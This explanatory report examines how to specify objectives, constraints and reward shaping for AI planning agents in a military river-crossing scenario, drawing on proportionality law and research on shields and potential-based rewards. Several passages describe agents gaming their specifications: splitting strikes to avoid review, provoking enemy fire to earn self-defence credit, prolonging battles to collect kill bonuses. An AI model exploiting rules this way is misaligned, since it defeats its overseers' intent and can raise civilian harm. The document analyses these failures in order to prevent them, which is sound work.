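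Their example is a tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. Below that level, the shield doesn't restrict the learning agent until the tank is nearly empty, when the shield opens the valve.

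To build a shield, an engineer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until", and adds a rough model of how the world can respond to each action. A program then treats the problem as a game between the agent and its environment, and finds every situation from which the agent can keep the rule forever, even if the environment always responds in the worst way the model allows. The shield permits only actions that lead to those situations. It can act before the agent chooses, by masking all but the safe actions, or afterward, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one.

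A shield behind the agent has to stay on after training because, as Alshiekh and colleagues explain, punishing the agent for each unsafe choice doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid such choices. The shield's safety guarantee holds only for what the model of the environment allows. If water flowed into the tank at 3 litres a second, faster than the model allows, the shield could let the tank overflow.

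Because the shield assumes the worst possible response, it cannot enforce a rule such as "Red never escalates". Red can escalate whenever it likes, so no action of Blue's would count as safe. Staffs can avoid this problem by writing escalation limits in terms of Blue's own conduct, such as no strikes across the border and no attacks on Red's early-warning radars. The shield can enforce these rules, but they only approximate the real concern, because forty permitted strikes in one night may alarm Red more than one forbidden strike would.

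The staff can also cap the probability of breaking a rule instead of requiring certainty that the agent will keep it. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) calculate, for each action, the highest achievable probability of keeping the rule over the next *k* steps. Their program does this while the agent is running, and only for situations the agent could soon reach, because working through every situation in advance takes enormous time and memory. Looking a short way ahead works better for preventing collisions than diplomatic failures, because a shield that looks only one hour ahead can't account for Red's delegation walking out two days after a strike.

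Filters of this kind also work with language models. In *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), an off-the-shelf language model assigns roles such as defend, scout, capture and neutralize to a team of pursuers. A separate filter then adjusts their movement commands to keep them within the safety and engagement limits. Pursuers chase a target in exactly the same way whether they are told to capture it or neutralize it, and only the filter's limits differ. If the filter failed, a pursuer sent to capture would presumably behave like one sent to neutralize. But the design enforces the limits outside the language model, so it doesn't rely on the model to follow a written rule.

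### Arkin's ethical governor

Years before this research, the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an *ethical governor*, a filter that sits between a robot's controller and its weapons and reviews every lethal action before the robot carries it out. Communications of the ACM reports that he took the idea to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and won three years of funding.

The governor stores each rule as a record of its source, its logical condition and whether it forbids or requires an attack. It keeps the law of war in long-term memory, which can be changed only with special two-key permission, and the current mission's rules of engagement in short-term memory. The governor checks the prohibitions first. If the attack breaks none of them, it looks for a rule that requires the attack. If there is no such rule, the robot does not fire. If there is one, the governor searches for a weapon and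 a release point that keep civilian harm low relative to the target's importance.

In one simulation, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside an area where it had permission to attack. The controller ordered a strike, but the governor blocked it because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. This was an easy case for the governor because somebody had already marked the cemetery on the map and the drone had identified the soldiers with confidence. Arkin calls accurate identification a major assumption. He and his colleagues built such scenarios to demonstrate the design, so the scenarios provide little evidence of how often it would fail.

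*Ronald C. Arkin*, Just Security's synopsis of Arkin's 2009 book, describes two related designs. One restricts which actions the robot can select, much as a mask does. The other reviews the robot's actions afterwards and updates its constraints. According to Communications of the ACM, it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department would use the system.

### Putting the limits in order

Designers can also rank their aims instead of weighting them. In a *lexicographic* ordering, the agent compares plans on the most important aim and considers the next one only to break ties. Ray and colleagues partly judge their agents this way, ranking any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it.

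A strict ordering that puts escalation first would make Blue's agent choose plan C, which has a 3% chance of escalation, over plan B, which has a 5% chance. The agent would give up 15 percentage points of its chance of holding the river to reduce the chance of escalation by 2 points. The staff can prevent this by treating all plans with less than a 10% chance of escalation as equally good on that criterion. The agent then chooses B on the remaining criteria. If every plan is above 10%, the agent still chooses the one with the lowest chance of escalation, whereas a simple cap would rule out every plan.

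### Where hard limits fail

A cap on the chance of escalation is only as reliable as the estimate of that chance. Suppose Blue's analysts put plan B's chance of escalation at 5% because one of 20 similar past demolitions led to escalation. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%, so plan B's true chance may well exceed the cap. If the staff requires the upper end of the interval to stay below 10%, it will reject B and probably C as well.

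Repeated planning can also push the total risk above the cap. If the agent makes a new plan each day, and each plan carries its own 5% chance of escalation, the chance of escalation over three days is about 14%. The staff should therefore give the agent one risk allowance for all 72 hours and deduct the risk of each day's plan from it.

Agents tend to settle just inside a limit because taking more of the permitted risk usually increases the reward. The Lagrangian method encourages this by lowering the penalty whenever the agent is inside the limit. A 500-metre limit fails if Red sees a strike 501 metres from the hospital as an attack on the hospital. The staff can set the limit tighter than its real tolerance, but a larger margin makes it more likely that no plan will satisfy the limit.

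Self-defence is hard to code even when the other rules are clear. If a Red battery across the border shells Blue's troops, a mask that blocks every cross-border strike also prevents Blue from firing back. An exception for units under fire would permit the response, but it also gives the agent a way around the rule. An agent that earns points for destroyed vehicles could send patrols where Red is likely to shoot at them, then strike back with permission. Giving no points for targets destroyed in self-defence removes most of that incentive.

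Ray and colleagues discuss a more basic objection, that a designer who writes a bad reward can just as easily write a bad constraint. They reply that constraints at least carry over from one task to another, since "do not strike a human" applies whatever a robot is building. This is a fair point about limits on areas and weapons, which an officer can check on a map or a list, but it helps much less with rules that depend on hostile intent.

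### What penalties do better

Penalties can express degree, whereas a 500-metre limit around the hospital puts a strike at 450 metres in the same category as a much worse one at 50. Some rules also have to give way in an emergency. A staff that limits each artillery battery to a certain number of shells would still want it to fire a few more to save a company from being overrun. *Position* criticizes penalties for turning hard requirements into trade-offs, but the staff wants a trade-off for a rule like this one.

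A fixed penalty can make learning easier too, because the agent gets a signal from the first step and can behave badly for a while as it learns to do better. The agent that obeyed all five of Roy and colleagues' rules was stuck because almost any change that might have led it to the goal broke one of them. But a penalty doesn't guarantee obedience, and the fire-support agent trained by Lee and colleagues still occasionally broke its firing limits. Occasional violations may be tolerable for an ammunition allowance, but they would be unacceptable for strikes on hospitals.

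A staff can therefore use a mask for rules that are absolute and easy to check, a cap for risks that it can estimate, and a penalty for limits that are a matter of degree. If the agent is trained, adding a success constraint, as Roy and colleagues did, helps prevent it from following the rules without accomplishing its task.

### Rules for the river crossing

Blue's staff could write the following rules for its agent.

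- The software deletes strikes across the border, cluster munitions and any strike within 500 metres of the hospital or the waterworks.
- Strikes between 500 metres and 1 kilometre from those sites carry a penalty that shrinks with distance.
- The chance of escalation may not exceed 0.10 over the whole 72 hours, and no single plan may exceed it either.
- Below that cap, the score still subtracts 20 times the chance of escalation, so that the agent does not treat the allowance as free.
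- The commander must approve the demolition of a bridge.
- Units under attack decide for themselves whether to return fire, and the agent earns nothing for what they destroy.
- If no plan passes, the agent proposes no attacks, reports which rule excluded each plan and asks the commander.

Under these rules the agent proposes plan B whether *V* is 100, 200 or 1,000, and the commander decides whether to drop the bridges. If she refuses, only plan C is left, which has a 70% chance of holding and 20 expected Blue deaths. She might then ask her superiors to relax one of the limits, as a commander with human planners would. The person with the authority to grant the request would see how much worse the available plans are under that limit.

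## Weighing military advantage, civilian harm and own losses

As a placeholder, Blue's staff has so far counted all deaths equally. To replace this rule, the staff must decide how many civilian deaths a military gain can justify, which the law of war regulates, and how much risk Blue's soldiers should accept to spare civilians, which the law mostly leaves open.

### The legal test

*Proportionality* is the rule against attacks that do too much harm to civilians for what they achieve. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Under article 57, planners must take all feasible precautions to keep such harm low, and must cancel or suspend an attack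 that turns out to be excessive. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck conclude in their study of customary humanitarian law that state practice has made the rule binding in both international and civil wars.

Many lawyers deny that this rule works like the formula an engineer might code, which would subtract a multiple of civilian deaths from military advantage and forbid any attack that scored below zero. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law notes that the law has no table for calculating proportionality. "Excessive" also can't mean "greater", because military advantage and civilian deaths have no common unit. At a 2007 course for US Army lawyers bound for Iraq, a panel of specialists gave explanations of the word that ranged from harm that would "shock the conscience" to harm that was merely unreasonable.

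A plan can also have the highest total score and still break the rule. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), civilian harm is lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and the expected harm was not excessive. Suppose that under plan B, Blue could close the bridges to traffic an hour before destroying them. This would save three of the five civilians but warn Red, lowering the chance of holding the river from 0.85 to 0.84. If holding the river is worth 100 points, closing the bridges lowers the expected score by one point. An agent that subtracts *w* points per civilian death would close them only if *w* is above one third. The duty to take precautions doesn't depend on *w*, although "feasible" leaves some room for military considerations.

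The law also applies to each attack, while the agent scores a whole plan. Suppose plan A consists of eight strikes. Seven of them kill one civilian each and together destroy 58 vehicles, and the eighth kills 33 civilians to destroy two trucks. Someone who sees only the plan's totals, 60 vehicles and 40 civilian deaths, can't tell that one strike killed so many civilians for so little. States often prefer to judge an operation as a whole, and lawyers disagree about where one attack ends and the next begins. But to catch the eighth strike, a staff has to test each strike before adding up the results.

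### Estimating the harm

*Collateral damage estimation* is the procedure for predicting what a strike will do to civilians. A 2009 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff sets out the American method, which has five levels. Analysts first check whether any school, house or other civilian object lies within the widest radius that the available weapons could affect. If one does, they narrow the choice of weapon, fuze and direction of attack until no civilian object remains inside the radius. They estimate casualties only if that fails, using the area affected, the number of people there at the time of the strike and the share of them the weapon would probably hurt.

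The estimate of 40 civilian deaths for Plan A could come from such a calculation. If the bombs affect 2,000 square metres of housing, with 40 people per 1,000 square metres at night, and kill half of those 80 people, the estimate is 40. It drops to 20 in the daytime if half the residents are at work. The method leaves out people passing in the street, because analysts cannot count them in advance.

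A *casualty cut-off value* is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander must refer a strike to higher authority. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, strikes likely to kill more than 30 civilians needed the approval of Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. The New York Times reported that commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he approved them all.

The cut-off of 30 expected civilian deaths determines who decides on a strike, but it doesn't replace the legal test. A strike that kills five civilians to destroy one truck may well be excessive, though it falls far below the cut-off. A planning agent that treats referral as a delay could avoid it by splitting one strike with 40 expected deaths into two with 20 each. To prevent this, the staff can add up the expected deaths from all strikes in the same area and compare the total with the cut-off.

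The quality of these estimates depends on people who study what surrounds a target, and the United States has recently cut most of their jobs. After heavy civilian casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon had placed such specialists in its regional commands under a programme called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked senior commanders in early 2025 which cut they would prefer. Nine chose the mildest option, a 65% staff cut, and two asked to keep the whole programme, but Hegseth cut more than any of them had advised. The command for the Middle East had warned that cuts would raise the risk of misidentifying targets.

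Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* reports that the Pentagon's civilian protection centre shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025. Service members now use software, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, to assess the civilian surroundings of a target. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* quotes a defence official who claims that Maven provides a "better layer of protection". Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reported that the Pentagon had also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

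In the first hours of the 2026 war with Iran, a strike on a school in Minab killed almost 170 people, most of them children. RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course*, a repost of reporting by The Atlantic, says that Iran's military had once occupied the building. The US government had intelligence that it had become a school, but this never reached the strike's planners. If their records still showed a military building, the expected civilian harm may have looked close to zero, in which case the plan would have been the same however heavily civilian deaths were weighted.

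By July 2026 the Pentagon was considering restoring up to half of the lost posts, after its inspector general found that the cuts may have broken the law. The proposal awaited Hegseth's signature. In September, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reported that the United States would not send a delegation to a multinational meeting on the subject at NATO headquarters, although it had co-founded the effort.

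### How far experts agree

Even with perfect estimates, Blue's staff would still need a value for *w*, and it might ask experts for one. The philosopher Daniel Statman and his co-authors tested whether experts would give similar answers. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020), a law journal article, reports the results, and *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) sets out the full design in Hebrew.

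They recruited 289 academics who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Each person read about two planned or past attacks, one on an enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small air base. In both cases, there was no way to gain the same advantage with less harm. Participants who considered the target legitimate could allow no civilian deaths, allow almost any number, name a maximum or decline to answer. Those who named a maximum gave these figures.

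| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median | Air base: middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| Public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

The experts understood the principle. Most avoided the two extreme answers, and on average they allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. But they disagreed on how many deaths to allow. Among academics, the 75th percentile answer for the headquarters was ten times the 25th percentile answer, and a few very large answers raised the mean to 2,027.

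Statman and colleagues also divided the interquartile range of the answers by the median, and counted a result of 1 or less as reasonable agreement. No expert group met that threshold for either target, even after the researchers separated Americans from the others. Non-American academics came closest, at 1.15 for the headquarters, and American officers were furthest away, at 5.43. Americans typically allowed more deaths than non-Americans and disagreed more among themselves, while academic field and combat experience made no real difference.

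Some participants saw a version of the question that mentioned 30 civilian deaths. That figure influenced the academics and the public, and the order of the two targets also influenced the academics. The researchers found neither effect among officers.

Between 66 and 196 people in each group named a number for each target, working from short descriptions. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a legal scholar who replied to the study, attributes part of the spread to different guesses about how useful each attack would be. That would be a factual disagreement, which better intelligence could reduce. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, by Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, reports an earlier experiment in which 331 legal experts' judgements about targeted killings responded to relevant facts. Still, a tenfold spread seems too wide for missing facts alone to explain.

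The researchers had hoped experts would supply the factor linking military value to permitted deaths. "Nobody can actually say what this number should be, this coefficient," Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan says in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*. Amichai Cohen, another legal scholar, replied that the proportionality rule was never meant to produce a number. He sees it as a duty of care to gather intelligence, plan to reduce harm, warn civilians and investigate afterwards. According to Cohen, international courts have convicted people for excessive harm only when they had also neglected precautions.

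Experts agree about extreme cases, so Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan don't conclude that armies should drop the proportionality rule. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up, suggests understanding proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person deciding. This approach would be hard to code, but it could guide the choice of the officer who approves the agent's plans.

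### What a weight does at the river

*Scalarization* means turning several objectives into one number, usually by a weighted sum. With holding worth 100 points and no term for escalation, Blue's staff can write

$$\text{Score} = 100h - \text{Blue deaths} - w \times \text{civilian deaths}$$

where *h* is the chance of holding and *w* is the number of soldiers' deaths that count as much as one civilian death.

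| Plan | Score before civilian deaths | Civilian deaths | *w* = 1 | *w* = 3 | *w* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: strike the assembly area in a town | 86 | 40 | 46 | −34 | −234 |
| B: drop the bridges and hold the bank | 77 | 5 | 72 | 62 | 37 |
| C: hold with troops only | 50 | 1 | 49 | 47 | 42 |
| D: strike headquarters and air defences across the border | 87 | 10 | 77 | 57 | 7 |

The agent chooses plan D when *w* is below 2, plan B between 2 and 6.75, and plan C above that. It never chooses plan A, because D scores higher before civilian deaths are counted and also kills fewer civilians. D therefore *dominates* A. The *Pareto front* is the set of plans that no other plan dominates, here B, C and D. The staff can calculate the front without choosing *w*, so they can discard A without settling any moral question.

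Experts disagree enough to change which plan is chosen. Suppose, as a simplification, that harm cancels out advantage at the number of deaths an expert allowed, so that halving the number doubles the weight on harm, *w*. If the median academic's answer about the headquarters corresponds to a *w* of 3, the middle half of the academics' answers correspond to values from 0.75 to 7.5. Each of the three plans on the front is the best choice for some value in that range.

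Poor estimates have a similar effect. If Blue's analysts consistently miss half of the civilian deaths, a *w* of 3 works like a *w* of 1.5, and the agent switches from B to D even though nobody has changed the weight.

### Soldiers' lives against civilians' lives

On the harm side, the legal rule covers only civilians and their property. Lawyers dispute whether an attacker may count the safety of its own soldiers as part of the military advantage. Blue's staff needs an answer because plan C saves four more civilians than plan B but loses twelve more soldiers.

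In *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror* (2005), the philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin rank a state's duty to limit deaths among its own soldiers below its duty to civilians who are its citizens or under its effective control, but above its duty to foreign civilians outside that control. They argue that a conscript is a citizen in uniform, and that the state needs a compelling reason to put him in danger.

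The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer answered in *Israel: Civilians & Combatants* (2009) that this ranking erodes the distinction between people who fight and people who don't. They imagine Hezbollah seizing an Israeli kibbutz and holding civilians. In one version the civilians are Israelis, and in others they are foreign volunteers or Lebanese villagers. Margalit and Walzer want the army to take the same care, and accept the same risk to its soldiers, in every version, though they don't require soldiers to accept unlimited risk.

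If the score subtracts *m* points for each Blue soldier's death, the agent's choice depends on *w* as follows.

| *m* | Chooses D | Chooses B | Chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *w* below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.75 | above 3.75 |
| 1 | *w* below 2 | 2 to 6.75 | above 6.75 |
| 2 | *w* below 2.6 | 2.6 to 9.75 | above 9.75 |

When *w* is 5, an agent that ignores its own side's losses chooses C, and one that counts them chooses B. Neither Kasher and Yadlin nor Margalit and Walzer give a value for *m* or *w*, but their views lead to different specifications. On Kasher and Yadlin's ranking, *w* may depend on whose citizens live in the town and who controls it. On Margalit and Walzer's view, *w* must be the same for everybody, and the staff can test their choice by asking which plan they would choose if the town were full of Blue's own citizens. Kremnitzer proposes a similar test, asking what civilian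 toll Blue would consider acceptable if the enemy had the same military advantage to gain.

### Plans that no weight selects

As with the escalation penalty, a Pareto front can include plans that the agent won't choose at any weight on civilian deaths. Suppose Blue had three other plans.

| Plan | Holding score | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 20 |
| Y | 70 | 12 |
| Z | 60 | 1 |

None of these dominates another. Y beats X only if 70 − 12*w* exceeds 90 − 20*w*, which requires *w* above 2.5. Y beats Z only if 70 − 12*w* exceeds 60 − *w*, which requires *w* below about 0.91. No weight satisfies both conditions, but if the staff caps civilian deaths at 15 and asks for the highest holding score, the agent chooses Y.

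Comparing Y with a lottery between X and Z shows why no choice of weights selects Y. If Blue chose X with probability 11/19 and Z otherwise, it would expect 12 civilian deaths, the same as under Y, but an average holding score of about 77, compared with 70 for Y. So for any weights, X or Z has a higher weighted sum than Y. A commander may still prefer Y, because she will fight this battle once and the lottery has a 58% chance of killing 20 civilians.

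### Whether one number is enough

The reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that maximizing a reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. Their reward was a single number, which they said could represent weighted combinations of objectives. They considered multi-objective learning a solution to special cases.

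In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied that a single number is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with only one entry. They pointed out that no linear weighting selects certain plans, and said that a single number cannot represent lexicographic orderings. They added that an agent trained on one number has no basis for adapting when priorities change.

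The first objection applies more to weighted sums than to single numbers. Blue's staff could set the agent's reward at 70 for plan Y, 60 for Z and 0 for X because it exceeds the cap. Any ranking of a few fixed plans, even a lexicographic one, can be turned into numbers this way. This is harder when outcomes vary continuously or when the agent must be rewarded at each step. With a cap of 15 deaths, the value of the next strike depends on how many people have already died, so the agent has to keep a running count.

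*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) identifies the conditions that preferences must meet for a single reward to represent them. Suppose a commander prefers holding the river to a stalemate, and a stalemate to a massacre. One of the conditions, continuity, requires her to choose some gamble between holding the river and a massacre over a guaranteed stalemate, if the chance of a massacre is small enough. If she refuses every such gamble, no single reward can represent her preferences. Most commanders accept tiny risks of disaster whenever they fire artillery near a town, so this limit may matter less in practice than in theory.

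Vamplew and colleagues' practical arguments for keeping objectives separate are stronger. Engineers usually aren't ethicists or lawyers, and may not be responsible for what the system does. The people who are responsible need to see which trade-offs are available. An agent that tracks each objective separately can report what it gave up, and can hand back a decision when it faces a trade-off unlike any it met in training. But separate objectives don't protect against bad measurements. An agent that scored holding the river accurately and civilian deaths wrongly would have misjudged Minab just as badly.

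### Whether to write the weight down

One argument for an explicit weight is that every choice implies one. A commander who refuses to assign a numerical value to life but orders plan B has acted as if *w* were between 2 and 6.75, given the other values in the score. If she orders C the next day in a similar situation, her staff can ask what changed. Elands and colleagues make a similar argument for explicit goal functions.

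Plan Y shows a gap in this argument. A commander who chooses Y hasn't revealed a weight, because no weight leads to that choice. She may be applying a limit instead, and an analyst who fits a weight to her decisions will misdescribe them.

Critics can also object that a staff may treat a written weight as permission. Once *w* is 3, they may accept any plan with a positive score, although the legal test still applies to each strike. A high enough value for the river will then justify almost any number of deaths. The 2003 cut-off gives this worry some support, since the extra review apparently stopped none of the strikes. An arbitrary figure of 30 influenced the academics in Statman's experiment, and a weight displayed on every screen might have the same effect. The officers in the experiment resisted the figure, however, and officers would be the ones using the software.

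An enemy who learned the weight given to civilian harm could move enough civilians near a headquarters to push the score of any strike on it below zero. States already keep their proportionality assessments secret, partly so that opponents can't predict their operations.

The staff can get most of the benefit of explicit weights without officially adopting any. It can calculate the weights that a proposed choice implies and show them to the commander as a check on consistency, while a lawyer reviews each strike separately. If the weights look absurd, the commander should reconsider the plan or the estimates behind it.

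### Giving the commander a set of plans

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning* keeps the rewards as a list, with separate entries for, say, holding the river, Blue deaths and civilian deaths. Some methods train a separate policy for each of many weightings, or one policy that takes the weights as an input. These methods can miss plans like Y. Other methods keep every policy that no other policy dominates, or repeat the search under a series of caps. The search finds X with a cap of 20 civilian deaths, Y with caps from 12 to 19, and Z with caps from 1 to 11.

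Vamplew and colleagues describe a cycle that uses such a set. The agent first computes the best policies for all the preferences its overseers might have. Then someone selects a policy, the agent carries it out, and the overseers review the result. If the government's priorities change, the overseers can select another policy from the set without retraining the agent. RAND's planner, by contrast, had no setting for risk.

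In 2020, Goodman and colleagues recommended considering this approach for wargames. Johan Källström and Fredrik Heintz had already tried it in 2019 on simulated fighter pilots designed to train with human pilots. Their agents learned to prioritize among conflicting objectives, but the researchers concluded that air combat still needed better algorithms. Air-to-air training also avoids the hardest trade-off, because it involves no civilians.

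A Pareto front can easily hold too many plans to be useful. If 1,000 plans had random, independent scores on each objective, about 7 would be on the front with two objectives and about 157 with five. Someone has to cut the list to a handful before a commander sees it, and the rule for cutting it can reintroduce hidden weights, so the staff should record that rule. The staff should also vary the order in which the software lists the plans, since order affected even the academics who specialize in these questions.

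At the river, the limits on escalation and cross-border strikes have already ruled out A and D, so the commander chooses between B and C. If the river is worth 200 points instead of 100, the weight at which C overtakes B rises from 6.75 to 10.5.

Before she chooses, the staff should look for a plan that makes the choice easier. Closing the bridges to traffic before the demolition reduces plan B's civilian deaths from five to two and lowers its score, before those deaths are counted, from 77 to 76. Plan C is then better only if *w* is above 26. Most of the officers who disagreed about B and C could accept this version of B, and the law already required Blue to consider it.

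## Adding intermediate rewards, and what the agent learns to value

Suppose Blue's agent learns in a simulator and gives orders once an hour. It makes 72 decisions before it receives its only reward, the result of the success test *S*. If that result is 0, it does not directly show whether the mistake came in hour 5 or hour 50. Designers therefore often add *intermediate rewards* for events such as destroying a vehicle or driving back a crossing. Researchers call this *reward shaping*.

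In some tasks, an untrained agent never reaches the final reward. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes a simulated dogfight in which an agent succeeds only by getting close to its opponent and pointing almost straight at it. An untrained agent may never do this, so the designers rewarded smaller steps. Kliem and Dasgupta (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play*, did the same in a naval capture-the-flag game and used the extra rewards to teach the agent to save energy.

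*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) measured the effect of such help in an online war game. Two players raise armies on a grid, see only the area around their own territory, and try to capture each other's base. The agent received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Because an untrained agent rarely stumbles on a base 17 or more steps away, the researchers began training with the bases 2 to 6 steps apart and moved them further apart in five stages.

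That agent had no intermediate rewards, yet it topped all ten weekly rankings during two months of public play and beat one of the two highest-rated humans by 189 games to 67. In a separate comparison, agents with intermediate rewards led agents without them by 150 rating points after a day of training, which corresponds to winning about 70% of games. After two days, the lead had fallen to 90 points, or about 63%. Intermediate rewards mainly saved training time, so a designer with a fast simulator and enough computers may not need them. But a detailed military simulator probably runs far more slowly than this game, which can produce 40 million turns a second.

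### A bonus that prolongs the war

Suppose a win pays 10, each enemy unit destroyed pays 1, and there is no discounting. The agent can win quickly and with certainty, destroying 5 units on the way. Or it can prolong the battle and destroy 20 units, with a 0.8 chance of winning. The expected rewards are

$$10 + 5 = 15 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.8 \times 10 + 20 = 28$$

An agent that maximizes this reward prolongs the war. The designer added the bonus only to speed up learning, but it changed the best policy. The agent now gives up a fifth of its chance of winning to get 15 more kills.

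A smaller bonus solves the problem only if it is below about 0.13 per kill. Raising the reward for a win above 75 would also work, but designers hesitate to use such large rewards. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), a platform for research on strategy games, avoided very large win rewards because of anecdotal evidence that they can make learning worse. It gave a reward of 10 for a win and 1 for each valid attack order, and it acknowledges that agents could get more reward from other behaviour than from winning.

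Rewards written by language models can have the same fault. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate, but it can still change which course of action scores best.

An agent can also collect intermediate rewards without making net progress towards its goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

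### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of intermediate reward that avoids both problems. The designer gives every state *s* a score Φ(*s*), called its *potential*. When an action moves the agent from state *s* to state *s*′, the agent receives an extra

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks. They also proved that any other form of extra reward may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

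The proof works much like adding up the climbs and descents on a hike, where the total depends only on the heights of the start and the finish. Over an episode of *T* steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero in the final state, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. That amount is the same for every policy, so it can't affect which one is best.

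In the war example, the potential could be the number of enemy units destroyed so far, reset to zero when the battle ends. Each kill still adds 1 to the reward when it happens, but the last step subtracts the total.

| | Quick win | Prolonged battle |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward for winning | 10 | 8 |
| Bonuses for kills | 5 | 20 |
| Total with plain bonuses | 15 | 28 |
| Repayment at the end | −5 | −20 |
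| Total with potential-based bonuses | 10 | 8 |

The quick win now scores higher, 10 to 8. If the designer forgets to set the final potential to zero, the agent keeps its intermediate rewards and prolongs the war again.

Forgetting the discount factor causes a similar error. Suppose γ is 0.9, the agent destroys one unit on the first step, and the battle ends on the third. The correct extra rewards are 0.9, −0.1 and −1, which add up to zero after discounting. If the designer uses the plain difference in potential instead, the rewards are 1, 0 and −1, which add up to 0.19 after discounting. If the battle lasts 21 steps, the total rises to 0.88 because the final −1 is discounted more, so the agent again gains by delaying the end of the battle.

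The formula also stops the cyclist from circling. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a simplified version in which every step has a reward of −1 and each step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so the cyclist gains 1 from each round trip and can repeat it forever. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the step back loses a further 3 and the round trip totals −2, the same as without the bonus.

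The result also holds against an enemy who adapts. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) proves that potential-based rewards leave a game's *Nash equilibria* unchanged. These are the combinations of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. But a game can have several equilibria, and the proof doesn't determine which one the agents will learn.

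Designers sometimes revise the potential while the agent trains. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that the intermediate rewards still cancel if each step uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. Suppose the agent receives 1 for destroying a launcher, and the designer then raises a launcher's value to 3, again without discounting. The next step must add 3 − 1 = 2, so that the total is zero after the final step subtracts 3. If the designer uses the new value for both states, that step adds nothing, and the agent ends up 2 points worse off for having destroyed the launcher before the change.

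### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers only the best policy, and projects often deploy an agent that has not found it. In the war example, a half-trained agent may still chase kills because it has not yet learned that the reward for them is later cancelled. If the training budget runs out at that point, the military gets an agent that prolongs battles even though a quick win would earn more reward.

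*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for several standard learning methods, adding potential-based rewards has the same effect as starting the agent with the potentials as its first estimates of how good each state is. The potential therefore matters a lot early on, before experience corrects those estimates. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that this equivalence holds for neural networks, but the intuition is useful. A poor first guess takes time to unlearn, and *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning without limit by steering the agent away from useful situations.

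The practical gain can also be small. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based and ordinary shaping on a simulated humanoid robot and found that learning was only marginally faster with potential-based shaping. But the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to their size, which helps when nobody knows the right size in advance.

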